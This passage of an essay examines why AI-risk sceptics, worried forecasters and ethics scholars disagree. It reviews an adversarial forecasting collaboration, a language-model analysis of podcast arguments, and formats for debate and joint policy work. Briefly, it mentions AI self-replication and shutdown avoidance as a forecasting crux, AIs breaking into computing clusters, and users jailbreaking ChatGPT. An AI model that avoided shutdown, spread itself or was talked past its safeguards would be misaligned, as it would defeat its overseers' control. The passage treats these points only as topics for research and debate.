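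The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* weighs several explanations for the disagreement. One is that the participants hadn't engaged properly or hadn't understood each other, but the researchers found moderate evidence against this. Another is that the two groups expected different things in the next few years. To test that, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But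 the researchers expected a top crux to close only about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the worried group's 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this as one of the most thought-provoking findings. It suggests that the sceptics doubted that a disaster would be fast and final more than they doubted that AI could go badly wrong.

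The researchers also suspected that the two sides' worldviews differed on more than AI. Sceptics tended to reason from how rarely such disasters happen and how slowly the world usually changes, while worried participants gave more weight to the argument that machines more capable than people would be something new. The orthogonality thesis is also a theoretical argument, so someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments can understand it completely and barely change their mind.

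Trammell says few sceptics study the later steps of the argument, but the sceptics in this study did, typically for about two working weeks. Most of them remained sceptical, so a safety researcher can't attribute their doubts to the ignorance that Field suspected. But the study had only 22 participants, and the researchers had recruited them because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

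The estimates are also old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the collaboration took place shortly after GPT-4 came out, so the participants might give different figures today.

Some readers doubted that the cruxes were clear enough to settle anything. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one asked whether a fairly modest feat would meet one of the criteria, or whether an AI would have to break into secured private computing clusters and run itself across them, which would take a team of human engineers. After the break-ins of 2026, people are likely to ask whether an AI has met such a criterion, and an unclear definition would let both sides claim to be right.

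An ethics scholar who shares Hanna's view of p(doom) couldn't have taken part, because the method depends on everyone giving a probability. Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute, defends the practice by arguing that people find it much harder to discuss policy disagreements without some reference probabilities. That is a good reason to ask forecasters for them, but it's less persuasive for people who disagree about which questions to ask, and the study didn't set out to recruit such people.

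### Taking arguments apart without the arguers

Researchers can also look for the point of disagreement without bringing the two sides together. For *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down what guests had said on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects, listed the premises behind each one, and sorted those premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements.

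The study compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. He expected people to have AI assistants that would block manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that there is no second chance after a fatal mistake.

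Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly more capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The question of recovery would have been a better topic for the Munk debate than whether AI "poses a threat".

LeCun and Yampolskiy were typical. The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and classified 82% as contradictory, versus 37% of the pairs on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships. The disagreements on existential risk came mainly from forecasts and from claims about cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions. For example, one guest might accept that a chatbot makes people less lonely but deny that this is real companionship. Koçak and colleagues note that the forecasters' adversarial collaboration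 also found a dispute that wasn't primarily moral.

About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which may lend some support to ethics scholars' complaint about hidden assumptions. Speakers stated more than 90% of their present facts and forecasts, but left out about 40% of their definitions and value judgements, presumably because these seemed obvious to them.

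However, the models had to supply the missing premises, on the assumption that each speaker was coherent. A speaker might not recognise the premises attributed to them. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The researchers did not judge whether any premise is true.

The larger problem is that the study sets optimists against pessimists, and most ethics scholars are neither. An ethics scholar who thinks that talk of extinction diverts attention from workers and minorities is judging priorities as well as making a forecast. Although LeCun and Yampolskiy share the same values, we can't safely conclude that she and a safety researcher do.

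Even if a scholar refuses every invitation to debate, others can use the method without her consent to work out where she disagrees, as long as she has explained her reasoning somewhere. Bender and Hanna's book and podcast would give the models plenty to analyse, but a refusal without reasons would not.

### Choosing a format

An ethics scholar who objects to one format for arguing can choose another. Formats differ in how much legitimacy they give the extinction argument, how much of her time they take, and how likely they are to reveal where the two sides disagree.

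| Format | Standing it lends | Work for the critic | Finding the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage debate | Most, because a host presents both sides to a crowd as worth hearing | Preparation and an evening | Unlikely, because speakers are trying to win |
| Written exchange | Some, among fewer readers | Hours for a blog post, months for a paper | Likely, if each side answers particular premises |
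| Adversarial collaboration | Little while it is in progress, more when researchers publish it | A median of 31 to 80 hours in the Forecasting Research Institute's study | Very likely, though it may not settle anything |
| Joint work on policy | Little, because partners needn't endorse each other's reasons | Depends on the policy | Unlikely, because partners can leave it aside |

These judgements rest on a few cases, and a good host can get better results. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. The hosts wanted to find common ground without forcing agreement, and to explore points overlooked in online arguments and "debate-style media". Bender's 2025 debate with Bubeck also went better than most, partly because its question was narrow. A scholar worried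 about lending legitimacy to extinction claims could accept an invitation of this kind and still decline to debate a motion on the end of the world.

Written exchanges give people time to find the premise they disagree about. Müller and Cannon argued with Häggström about paperclips in print, and it was clear what they disagreed about. Torres asked in a 2025 bioethics journal article whether extinction by superintelligence would be so bad, and *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* replied that the topic was relevant but the argument needed correcting at several points. But a scholar answering this month's newspaper story can't wait a year for a journal.

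Adversarial collaboration is the most demanding method for its participants, and it produces a precise account of the disagreement rather than a resolution. The institute's researchers later published their study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about exploring the method's limits. The exercise would probably work better for ethics scholars and safety researchers if they looked for cruxes about policy, by asking what evidence would persuade each side to support a particular law. They would not have to estimate a probability of doom.

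People can also work on policy together without settling the argument. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two communities aim for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory for agreeing on what to do while disagreeing on why. Häggström takes the same view and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when users were already tricking it into producing racist slurs and drug recipes, Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it had the same problem, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

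Joint work might still draw attention to extinction risk at the expense of AI ethics, but the limited evidence so far suggests otherwise. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's finding that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after the two open letters, and an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Other events in 2023 might explain the gains, and Häggström calls neither result conclusive.

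Torres would object that the partners can't be trusted. Trust matters little for a rule requiring outside tests of new models, because each side gets what it wants as soon as the rule takes effect, whatever the other side hopes to build later. It matters a great deal for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a safety researcher who wants superintelligence once it is safe would eventually want to lift the ban. Torres would be right to ask about that before signing anything.
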